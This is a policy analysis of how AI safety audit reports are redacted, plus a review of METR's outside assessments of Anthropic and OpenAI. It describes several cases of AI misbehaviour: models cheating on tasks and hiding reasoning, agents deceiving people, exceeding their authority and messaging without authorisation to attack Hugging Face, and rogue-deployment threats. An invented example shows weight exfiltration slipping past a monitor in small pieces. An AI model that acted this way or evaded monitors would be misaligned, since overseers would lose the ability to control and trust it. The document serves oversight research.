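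The sharp improvement in 2025 is disputed. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests that inspectors may have become more lenient after the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. It estimates that the four largest firms would have had a combined rate of 14 to 17 per cent instead of 8 if the earlier trend had continued, and puts the odds that chance explains the fall from 2024 at 1 in 14,000. The calculation cannot distinguish better audits from more lenient inspections, and the article presents its explanation as speculative. The public has little evidence to settle the question, partly because the law keeps inspectors' criticisms of a firm's quality controls private for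 at least 12 months, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on KPMG.

Thomson Reuters reports that the combined rate for the four firms had earlier risen from 12 per cent in 2020 to 26 per cent in 2022. This gives some reason to think that the changes partly reflect how strictly the PCAOB judged the firms, since the alternative is that the largest firms became much worse and then much better within five years.

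This argument is possible only because inspectors re-examined financial auditors' files and published what they found. Nobody yet has the job of inspecting AI safety audits, so if a third of them lacked enough evidence for their conclusions, the public would probably not find out.

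## Deciding what to redact and telling readers what was removed

After an auditor signs a full report, someone has to decide how much of it other people may read. Companies have both good and bad reasons to keep parts of it secret, and readers can't tell from a blacked-out passage which kind applies.

### The case for secrecy

Publishing a weakness helps anyone who wants to exploit it. Suppose an audit report explains in March how to turn off the imaginary developer's monitor, and the developer takes until June to repair the weakness. For three months, intruders and any AI agent that can search the web can read the instructions. A later model might also learn them in training, because developers train models on large parts of the public web. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) and METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) both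 end with a "canary", a string of characters that helps developers find a document and keep it out of training data. Other companies may have built similar monitors, so intruders could still exploit a flaw elsewhere after one company has repaired it.

Anthropic and OpenAI also fear that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. This is plausible because the field is small. In February and March 2026, METR held non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the same time, probably more than anyone at one of those companies knew about the other three. Evaluators could also pass on information without meaning to, since someone who has watched an expensive training method fail at one company can hardly forget it when talking to engineers at the next.

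Evaluators can also be hacked. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public AI models and spent a substantial amount of its credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through an access point METR had exposed by mistake. METR treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security afterwards.

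Engineers will also probably write more frankly about a failure if they don't expect their words to be published. And while audits are voluntary, a company that regrets inviting outsiders can stop doing so. Reuters reports that when METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents influenced how the two organisations drafted, edited and redacted their report.

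These are serious arguments, but they support different measures. The danger from publishing a weakness largely ends once everyone affected has fixed it, so it justifies delay better than permanent secrecy. The fear that evaluators will take secrets to rivals justifies controls on evaluators, since redacting a public report doesn't stop someone who has read the original. Reuters mentions two controls under discussion: company employees would watch embedded teams at work, and evaluators at one developer could not work at another at the same time.

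Evaluators also have their own controls. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, gives unreleased models codenames such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers on an evaluation see what the model writes. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also allows only approved devices to access most of its services and monitors its systems for signs of a breach. It says that its security controls contributed to its SOC 2 Type 1 certification, though a Type 1 report doesn't show whether the controls work in practice. The argument from candour is much weaker when a law requires audits than when they are voluntary.

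The most difficult passages are those that contain both a trade secret and evidence about risk, because redacting them can be justified and still deprive readers of something important. In its 2025 review, METR relied on Anthropic's estimate of the increase in effective computing power that had gone into Claude Opus 4, a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms. The estimate helped METR judge whether the model might be dramatically more capable than an earlier one, but it could also have helped Anthropic's competitors. METR agreed that Anthropic should redact it, while acknowledging that it was material to its assessment. At METR's suggestion, the published report at least told readers that METR had seen such an estimate.

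### Removing only what does the harm

Anthropic had asked METR to comment publicly on Anthropic's redactions. METR considered what kind of material was removed and how much, whether it agreed with the stated reasons, whether the redactions reasonably balanced the company's legitimate interests against the public's interest in transparency, and whether they were material to METR's disagreements with the report. It used the same four tests again in 2026.

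These tests are for judging redactions that a company has already proposed. Someone who has to redact a full report could work in this order:

1. The auditor lists the findings and, under each one, the facts a reader needs to judge it.
2. The company marks the passages it wants to remove. For each, it writes down who could misuse the passage, what they could do with it, and whether it is already public.
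3. The auditor and the company look for the smallest change that would prevent that harm. If the company cannot describe any harm, the passage stays.
4. The auditor rereads the remaining text as a whole, to check that each finding still makes sense and that the surviving details do not together reveal what the company removed.
5. The company marks every removal where it occurs, with the kind of information, the ground, and a date for reconsidering it if the reason is temporary.
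6. The auditor compares the public summary with the full report and signs a redaction statement.

The auditor's list has to come first. Otherwise the two sides will bargain over individual passages, and a series of small concessions may remove an important finding.

| Ground | Harm from publication | Who could do it | Least removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Copying a method without paying for the research | Competing developers | The recipe and its quantities. The purpose of the method stays |
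| Cybersecurity | Breaking into a system or evading a monitor | Intruders and the company's own agents | Names of systems and settings, and the steps of an attack. The existence and size of the gap stay |
| Public safety | Building a weapon or getting past a model's refusals | Terrorists and other criminals | The dangerous instructions, or the prompt that produced them. How often the model complied stays |
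| National security | Learning what a government is testing or cannot defend | Foreign intelligence services | The agency and any classified detail. The failure in the company's safeguards stays |
| Personal data | Harassment, or retaliation against someone who spoke up | Strangers online, managers, future employers | Names and identifying details. What the person did, and roughly how senior they were, stays |

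Personal data is not a separate ground for redaction under the Illinois Act, although a developer could rely on a privacy law that forbids publication. Trade secrets are probably the easiest ground to apply too broadly. In its 2026 review, METR examined five redactions, four of which Anthropic had labelled "intellectual property protection". One of those four contained no intellectual property, though METR agreed that it was commercially sensitive. To redact a similar passage from an Illinois audit report, a developer would have to show that it was a trade secret or met another ground.

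The fifth redaction was made for "public safety reasons", and METR would have listed "operational security" as a reason too. METR also thought that Anthropic could have published part of one redacted passage with little downside. None of this was scandalous, but outsiders could not have noticed these problems without the original text.

### One page, before and after

The next table shows a page of findings about the imaginary developer's monitor. The cluster, the setting and the people are invented.

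| Full report | Redacted report |
|---|---|
| In March, the monitor received 1,056,000 of 1,200,000 internal sessions (88 per cent). | In March, the monitor received 88 per cent of internal sessions. (Session counts removed: trade secret.) |
| The other sessions ran on the research cluster Heron-4, where the setting "skip_review" turns the monitor off. | The other sessions ran on one research cluster, where a setting turns the monitor off. (Names of cluster and setting removed: cybersecurity.) |
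| Agents on Heron-4 were making training tasks for the next model out of failed coding sessions, in a ratio of three easy tasks to one hard one. | Agents on this cluster were preparing training tasks for the next model. (Method removed: trade secret.) |
| The monitor missed 3 of 40 planted attempts to copy the model's weights. In all three, the agent sent the file in pieces of less than 2 megabytes. | The monitor missed 3 of 40 planted attempts to copy the model's weights. All three used the same technique. (Technique removed: cybersecurity, until repair or 1 December, whichever is earlier.) |
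| In one unmonitored session, the model gave correct instructions for stabilising a toxin. Appendix C reproduces them. | In one unmonitored session, the model gave correct instructions that could help someone make a biological weapon. (Toxin and instructions removed: public safety.) |
| Another 310 unmonitored sessions were part of a classified test for the Department of Energy. | Other unmonitored sessions were part of a test for a government agency. (Agency and number of sessions removed: national security.) |
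| Anna Holt, an engineer, reported the bypass to Peter Lund, the head of monitoring, on 14 January. He did nothing until we asked about it in April. | An engineer reported the bypass to a senior manager in January. The manager did nothing until we asked about it in April. (Names, job title and exact date removed: personal data.) |

Suppose the developer had also asked to remove two figures. The first, 88 per cent for cybersecurity, would stay because the developer could not explain how an intruder would use a percentage. The developer would have a better case for removing the second, "3 of 40", because an attacker who learns that the monitor misses about one attempt in 13 may decide that it is worth trying. But that figure would stay too, because an attacker who does not know the technique would face worse odds, and readers need the figure to judge the developer's claim that the monitor catches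 90 per cent of attempts.

The developer also wanted to cut the whole passage about the manager, arguing that colleagues would recognise him even without his name. They probably would, and some of them would already know the story. But the passage is the only evidence on the page that a senior person knew about the gap and left it open for months, which is a finding about the company's internal controls. Giving his rank instead of his title keeps that finding while preventing most strangers from identifying him.

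When rereading the page, the auditor may discover that the developer once posted a job advertisement naming Heron-4 as the cluster where agents prepare training tasks. Anyone could then use the advertisement to recover the name from the third row. The sensible response is to restore the name, since it was never secret, and to keep hiding the setting and the technique.

### Blacking out and the alternatives

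Blacking out a passage is crude, but it shows readers where text is missing and roughly how much. A paraphrase, which most of the rows above use, preserves more of the meaning, but it looks like ordinary text, so readers will not notice it unless someone marks it. During Anthropic's review of METR's 2026 text, METR reworded one minor criticism so that it revealed less about how Anthropic had changed its training between two models. METR disclosed the change in an appendix, and readers could not have detected it otherwise.

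Combining figures into an average hides details. The 88 per cent figure is an average over several clusters, one of which had no monitoring. If the redacted report gave only the average, readers might assume that every cluster had a small gap in monitoring and not realise that agents could work unobserved in one of them.

Anonymising is useful when a report covers several companies. In METR's pilot early in 2026, the four participants could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. Companies may let an evaluator publish anonymised facts that they would not let it publish under their names. But a customer who reads that one of four companies failed to monitor some of its agents does not know which company to question, and the other three also come under suspicion.

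Delaying publication works best for a weakness that the company can repair. The delay needs a fixed end date, because a delay "until repair" would let a company hide how slowly it makes repairs.

### How redaction misleads

A company might redact a finding simply because it is embarrassing. On the invented page, the finding most likely to be removed for this reason is the manager's inaction. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research forbids redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable, but other contracts may be looser. Reuters saw one that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Almost everything an auditor sees inside a company is confidential, so a company with such a clause could block an embarrassing finding by citing confidentiality.

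Redaction sometimes removes the evidence for a conclusion but leaves the conclusion in place. If the developer removed every figure and left "the auditor found significant gaps in monitoring", readers could not tell whether the gap was 1 per cent or 60 per cent. This can hurt the auditor as much as the public, because a company can easily dismiss a severe conclusion as opinion when nobody can see the evidence for it.

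The summary may be less critical than the report. The developer could write, "The auditor confirmed that our monitor receives the great majority of internal sessions and recommended ways to extend it." That sentence accurately reflects the first row of the page but omits the last. An auditor can catch this by checking that each finding in the original list has a corresponding sentence in the summary.

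Unmarked removals are the worst kind, because readers cannot allow for text they do not know is missing. If the developer deleted the row about the toxin without marking the gap, the rest of the page would still make sense.

Leaving evidence out of a report can have the same effect as redacting it. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions in the section. But the section relied substantially on non-public evidence, including a staff survey and internal monitoring, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out. A report with no redactions can therefore still withhold much of the evidence it is based on. Strict rules about redaction could also encourage companies to write less down.

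### Who should decide

| Who decides | Advantage | Weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company alone | It knows its own secrets | It also knows which findings are embarrassing | Illinois audit reports |
| The company, with an auditor who may object publicly | Readers learn about bad redactions | The auditor may want to be invited back | METR's comments on Anthropic's redactions |
| A regulator | It can weigh the public interest and compel publication | It needs technical staff and must hold the full report securely | Hypothetical |
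| A neutral third party | It has no stake in the findings | One more outsider learns the secrets, and someone has to choose and pay that person | Hypothetical |

The company has to propose the redactions, because often nobody else knows which details are secret, but it shouldn't make the final decision. The best arrangement is probably for the auditor to object publicly, without revealing the secret, and for a neutral person to settle the remaining disputes by a deadline. A retired judge with a technical adviser could do this for several companies, reading only the disputed passages. A regulator would have more authority, but no state agency currently has a clear right to the full report.

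An auditor's right to object is worth less if the company can suppress the whole review. Anthropic had a general veto over METR's two 2026 reviews, which METR attributes to the process still being a pilot. In future, METR wants companies that review its text to be limited to requesting redactions. The veto was less of a danger because METR could say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people would have noticed if no review appeared. The four companies in METR's pilot could back out more easily. Each could withdraw at any time before it approved the use of its non-public information, and the public would not have known that it had taken part.

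Companies and evaluators were still arguing about these rights in October 2026. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. Both companies disputed this account at least in part. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. Reviewing new firms' reports is understandable for security reasons, but these firms also have the least established reputations and the greatest need for a second contract, so they are the least likely to resist an improper request.

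OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. In June, METR needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team for its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. If the purpose is to protect secrets, security engineers and researchers seem better qualified to decide what is dangerous to disclose. Communications staff are responsible for the company's reputation, and they probably think about it when they read a critical report.

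### METR's redaction statement

METR puts its redaction statement near the top of a report. In the four-company pilot, METR told readers that the companies had redacted nothing that mattered to its conclusions, apart from the removals it pointed out. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, has almost the same statement but names OpenAI as the company that made the redactions.

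The device resembles an auditor's opinion because a reviewer who has seen the whole text gives a short conclusion about it to readers who have not. METR also borrows the auditors' word "qualified", apparently for a statement that discloses an important removal. If the developer on the invented page had insisted on hiding the coverage figure, a qualified statement might read: "Except for the share of sessions that the monitor received, the company removed nothing important to our conclusions."

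METR's standard statement is awkward because it begins with "except" even when there may be nothing to warn readers about. In a financial auditor's qualified opinion, "except" means that something is wrong. METR's readers have to search the whole report for explicit notes to find out whether anything is. METR could fix this by adding the number of such notes, even when it is zero.

The test of importance is also narrow, because a removal counts only if it was important to the reviewer's conclusions. METR says it noted removals in the pilot only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it calls a subjective judgement. A reader who wanted to dispute a conclusion might have needed supporting detail that was removed without notice.

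The redaction statement also doesn't cover everything a company's influence can change. METR admits that it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite striking comparisons between the companies. Dropping claims it can't defend is ordinary good practice, but avoiding comparisons is more questionable, since readers may reasonably want to know which company has the weakest safeguards. According to Reuters, METR and Redwood also changed the structure, emphasis and tone of the Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's feedback. They disclosed this and stood by their findings, but someone who read only the redaction statement would not have known about the changes.

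A list of the kinds of material removed would help readers. After METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, METR staff member Lucas Sato gave such a list in an online comment. METR had removed details of a checklist of assumptions it had asked OpenAI to confirm, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to the company. He added that none of this had affected METR's conclusions. The list takes three lines and reveals no secrets, and a reader who wanted to study the model's reasoning would learn from it that some of the evidence was missing.

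METR and Redwood could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions in their summer study of the company's internal monitoring, though they expect more transparency in future evaluations, according to a Reuters report in *The Straits Times*. They published this restriction, so readers know that OpenAI may have removed material even though the summary marks no redactions.

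## What outside reviews of AI companies have published so far

Between October 2025 and November 2026, outsiders with non-public access published at least eleven reviews of AI developers' claims, safeguards or conduct. METR took part in all eleven, sometimes with Redwood Research, so they reflect one organisation's methods. In some, reviewers checked a company's written argument about risk, which is the closest anyone has come to auditing a self-report. In others, they tested a model, attacked a monitoring system or investigated an incident.

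### Anthropic's two sabotage reports

On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave METR a draft of its first report on the risk of sabotage. Anthropic defined sabotage as actions a model takes on its own, against its developer's intentions, that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might deliberately do safety research badly or poison the training data of its successors. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's deployed models was very low but not fully negligible. This conclusion relied on three claims about Claude Opus 4: it was unreliable at long and complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

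METR spent about ten weeks on the review. It read the unredacted report, an internal review by another Anthropic team and sample data from earlier tests, and it questioned staff in writing and on calls. Anthropic also let METR talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

METR's questions led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. METR had listed the assumptions it wanted to make and asked Anthropic whether each was true. One was about training that affects the model's written reasoning. If a developer penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to cheat without writing about it, which makes monitors that read its reasoning less useful. Anthropic first answered that its training had put a negligible amount of this pressure on the model's reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found evidence that the amount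 might not have been negligible.

METR wanted to check the other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them. Anthropic posted an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other employees privately, which was more freedom than Apollo had at OpenAI a year later. METR completed only one interview before publishing, and noticed no substantial inconsistency between that employee's account and the checklist. It could not directly verify the computing power estimate that Anthropic redacted.

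METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of its 22-page review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones. The published version lists 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of the others. The main remaining disagreement was about hidden aims. METR thought Opus 4 could in theory act on bad aims out of something like instinct, without putting them into words, which would make Anthropic's tests less reassuring than the company claimed. METR considered this unlikely, given the model's limited abilities. Anthropic checked the review for confidential information before publication and changed nothing.

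The second sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, went through a faster review. METR received a draft on 11 February 2026, asked for clarification on more than two dozen points, and sent Anthropic its own draft two weeks later. Anthropic then revised its report, and METR (2026) published separate reviews of the original and revised versions, which lets readers see which criticisms the company answered. METR dropped two significant issues and six minor ones because of the revisions.

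METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it was less impressed with the argument than it had been in October. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests, and METR recorded its view of that claim as "uncertain". Models can often recognise an artificial test, and Anthropic had not examined in depth how this affected the results. METR had also seen the model cheat on 19 runs of METR's own programming tasks, compared with 5 for the previous version, although it had not checked the two models in the same way.

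Anthropic's evidence that the model could not do dangerous research by itself came mainly from a survey of 16 employees. According to the sabotage report, none of them believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. But Anthropic's system card gave a fuller account, which METR cited in its review. Three employees had at first called such a replacement likely, and two had thought it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them, a criticism it could make by comparing two public documents.

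Private answers sometimes made METR more confident and sometimes less. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. It then told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model's real performance was probably lower. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more likely to expect undetected errors in the report's other experiments. METR also recommended that Anthropic extend monitoring of its coding agent, Claude Code, from 10 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

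### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the evidence

In May 2026 METR reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion but found the report's evidence for it inadequate, and would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the report alone.

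METR's main objection was again to a staff survey, which it thought was too small, with questions that were too coarse and framing that could influence the answers. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to surveys like this. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no", and thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree well before it could do all of the research alone.

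In financial auditing terms, METR gave an unqualified opinion on the report's conclusion and an adverse opinion on its supporting evidence. A company could quote the first opinion and omit the second without saying anything false. METR based its agreement on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and the absence of any public sign that the model had automated an important field.

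It had relied on similar evidence in March, when it wrote that it would have been less confident if the public had not already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but it comes too late to help a company decide whether to release a model. It is also unavailable for models that a company uses only internally.

In October 2026, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's next risk report, published in August. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The result seems to have been much the same. According to a heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed that the risk is low.

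### A hundred pages on how fast Anthropic is moving

The largest review so far examined how fast Anthropic's research is moving and how much of that speed comes from AI. If AI systems do more and more of the building of their successors, the risks could grow faster than anyone can prepare for them. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR analysed internal data for about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October 2026. METR published the results on 5 November.

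Anthropic gave METR a kind of access it had not had before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's list of what it received, which includes test scores for unreleased models, training compute, spending on AI agents, staff surveys and about 15 interviews with key employees. Anthropic withheld a small number of items as too sensitive. In return for giving access, Anthropic could redact anything it liked. METR kept the right to describe its access, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and to state whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

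METR's full report was about 100 pages. As their agreement allowed, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might slow Anthropic's research.

The public summary includes METR's main finding, an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times. The public evidence is an index of many test scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR thought that AI's own contribution probably explained most of the present acceleration, and it saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. It was not confident about the bottleneck, because its understanding had changed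 several times as more detailed data arrived, as thezvi reports.

The growth of the index is public and has a stated margin of error, so a sceptic can at least argue about whether test scores measure the right thing. The claim that AI caused most of the speed-up is much harder to assess from outside. Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but those figures came from interviews and informal Slack polls. METR itself found such ratings hard to interpret, consistent with its criticism of Anthropic's surveys in May. Scripps News adds that METR's team had some disagreements about the findings and that the redactions limited how it could present more detailed estimates.

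Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about.

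The second argument is fair, since rivals would certainly study a list of what had worked, but it explains the removal of methods better than the removal of the bottleneck analysis. A sentence such as "we found no shortage of training data" would help a rival very little, and readers need it to judge whether the acceleration will continue. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may be pleased to hear that a company's research has doubled in speed, so publishing this finding was not especially awkward for Anthropic. thezvi would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary to get the report, and suggested that Congress subpoena the full text.

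Whether Anthropic had crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety framework was still unsettled in early November. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who described the report as her colleagues' work, wrote that the company seemed to have crossed it. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where it stood against the framework.

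### Four kinds of review at OpenAI

Anthropic has mostly asked METR to review its arguments. Outside reviews of OpenAI have been more varied, and none of them is a full assessment of a risk report.

The earliest review concerned gpt-oss, the downloadable model whose worst possible uses OpenAI tried to estimate by experiment. METR was one of the outside advisers on the method. On 23 October 2025 it published a summary that gives its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up, according to METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications. This is peer review, with the useful addition that both sides put the reviewer's requests on record. METR's advice came early enough to change the experiment, which a review of a finished risk report cannot do.

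In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, with access to the final model, a version with fewer safeguards and the model's unedited reasoning. METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same tools. In one case it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

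The estimated time horizon depended on how METR counted the attempts in which the model cheated. Counting them as failures gave about 11 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR's tasks give reliable answers. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's "critical" threshold for AI that improves itself, based on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and the general trend in AI progress.

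METR was also somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed the model's cheating and concealment during internal use and had told METR about them, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. METR listed OpenAI's "extensive monitoring" of internal use as another reason for reassurance. It added that if later models seemed to misbehave less, they might have learned to avoid detection, and that nobody could rule this out without deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

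METR obtained some of that access within a month, when it and Redwood Research tested the monitoring system from inside OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. The flaws they found make METR's June assessment considerably less reassuring. METR was right that OpenAI's monitoring caught some incidents, but it could not tell from the incidents OpenAI reported how many others the system might miss.

The findings became public only on 22 October. The published summary covers the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding the system during the test, as Reuters reported in *The Straits Times*. The reviewers said they had not intended the pilot to provide full public transparency about the monitoring, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. That is legitimate for a test meant mainly to help the company repair its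 defences, but it makes the summary weak evidence of how good the monitoring is now.

Two METR employees and one from Redwood investigated the attack on Hugging Face after the test but before its publication. They worked at OpenAI for six days in all. Their report, published in August, mostly covers 7 to 13 July. They concluded that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, after the agents found a way to exchange messages without OpenAI's authorisation.

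METR disclosed that its review did not cover earlier incidents during training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, or how OpenAI had investigated the attack and planned to prevent another one. The investigators also could not run new tests on the main model involved, because OpenAI had taken it out of use. Their report is therefore an outside account of what the agents did that week and gives no assurance about what the company did afterwards.

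### Four companies in one report

In its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, METR asked whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could begin a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR did not start from any company's own argument.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its secrets METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report using only the information it was free to share. The companies received a draft as a courtesy a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. They had no right to approve the final text, although they could have left the project earlier without being noticed.

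METR organised its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It gave agents eight open-ended challenges as well as standard tests, collected incidents from the companies, and examined how well their monitoring worked. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for its supporters, describes agents that routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish a hard task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. It concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment in February or March, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. It expected this conclusion to become less reassuring within months.

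Some of this evidence came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking its monitoring system, much as METR and Redwood later attacked OpenAI's. The researcher defeated the monitors with modest effort. But METR adds that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and planning, which an AI agent would normally have to write down as reasoning. METR therefore thought that the agents of the time would have great difficulty defeating the monitors.

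The report gives a better picture of the industry than a review of one company could. It is much less useful for holding any of the four companies to its commitments. METR found that monitoring systems varied in quality, but readers cannot tell from that finding whether Google's or Meta's was the weak one.

### Can a review be independent if the company controls the text?

Critics of the Hugging Face report argued that such a review would not be called independent in any other industry. OpenAI could redact the text, supplied the computing power and would decide whether to invite the reviewers again. A commenter on METR's summary of the four-company report argued more generally that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

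In June, METR conceded that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and told readers not to treat the test as robust oversight on the public's behalf. It defended the arrangement mainly by describing how it worked in practice. METR had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, and it did not change any conclusions or its tone because of the company's review. It could publish anything that depended only on public information without asking OpenAI. METR also argued that evaluators need to try out these arrangements now, and that a formal oversight relationship would make that harder.

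The published record gives some evidence that METR can criticize the companies it reviews. The May review found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and showed that Anthropic had miscounted a survey. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, as a company that wanted only praise would have done, but it let METR publish. METR also takes no fees, and according to its *Updates*, donors had promised it around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. If OpenAI or Anthropic stopped working with it, METR would lose access but could keep operating.

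But the record includes only reviews that companies allowed to be published. If a fifth company had left the *Frontier Risk Report* halfway through because the findings were bad, the published report would look the same. An informal understanding also works only while both sides want it to, and a company is most likely to abandon it when a finding is very damaging.

The critics therefore seem right that these reviews are not independent in the sense that matters for accountability, even though METR formed its own opinions. Published criticism that the company could have blocked deserves a good deal of weight, and more than reassurance does, because the company had no reason to object to reassurance.

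### The record so far

In the table, "control" means the company's power over the published text.

| Review | Time and access | What the public got | Control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss testing method, OpenAI (October 2025) | Several weeks. Methods and results | Summary of recommendations | Approval | Advice on method |
| Sabotage report on Opus 4, Anthropic (October 2025) | Ten weeks. Unredacted report, internal documents, staff | 22-page review | Check for confidential material. No changes | Agreed with conclusion. Prompted a correction |
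| Sabotage report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic (March 2026) | Three weeks. Unredacted report, written answers | Two reviews, the first 25 pages long | Redaction and veto | Agreed with conclusion. Disputed some evidence |
| Monitoring, Anthropic (March 2026) | Three weeks. Internal systems | Account of the exercise | Unclear | Found weaknesses |
| Automated research, Anthropic (May 2026) | Non-public documents | Two versions of the review | Redaction and veto | Agreed with conclusion. Found evidence inadequate |
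| Rogue deployments, four companies (May 2026) | One-month window. Internal models, questionnaires | Public report. Private reports stayed with the companies | Redaction and silent exit, but no veto | METR's own conclusion. No verdict on each company |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI (June 2026) | Model, unedited reasoning, written answers | Summary | Approval | Below the critical threshold. No reliable measurement |
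| Hugging Face attack, OpenAI (August 2026) | Six days on site. Records of agents' work | Report | Redaction | Account of the agents. Company's response not examined |
| Misalignment section, Anthropic (October 2026) | Unclear | Review | Unclear | Agreed that risk is low. Questioned method |
| Monitoring, OpenAI (October 2026) | Three weeks. Code, documents, some staff | Broad summary of 61 pages | Redaction that reviewers could not disclose | Found weaknesses. Repairs not verified |
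| Pace of research, Anthropic (November 2026) | 11 weeks. Internal data, about 15 interviews | Redacted version of about 100 pages | Redaction of anything | Progress about twice as fast. Most key evidence removed |

Four of the eleven reviews examined a company's written argument that some risk was low. In each, METR agreed with the conclusion but found fault with the reasoning or evidence. All four arguments were Anthropic's, so no other company has had a published argument about risk checked this way. METR also caught at least three factual problems: the answer about training pressure, the flattering summary of the survey of 16 employees, and the miscounted response.

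Both attacks on working monitoring systems exposed weaknesses. This is partly because people who spend three weeks looking for weaknesses usually find some, so the results don't show that the systems were poor. But they are consistent with the distinction auditors make between a control that looks sound on paper and one that works. Reviewers who only read a company's description of its monitoring are likely to miss the weaknesses found in these two exercises.

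The things outsiders could not test are just as varied, and include Anthropic's estimates of computing power, the true abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol (the main model in the Hugging Face attack), and OpenAI's repairs to its monitoring. None of the eleven reviews set out to determine whether a company had followed its whole safety framework, which auditors in Illinois will have to determine from 2028.

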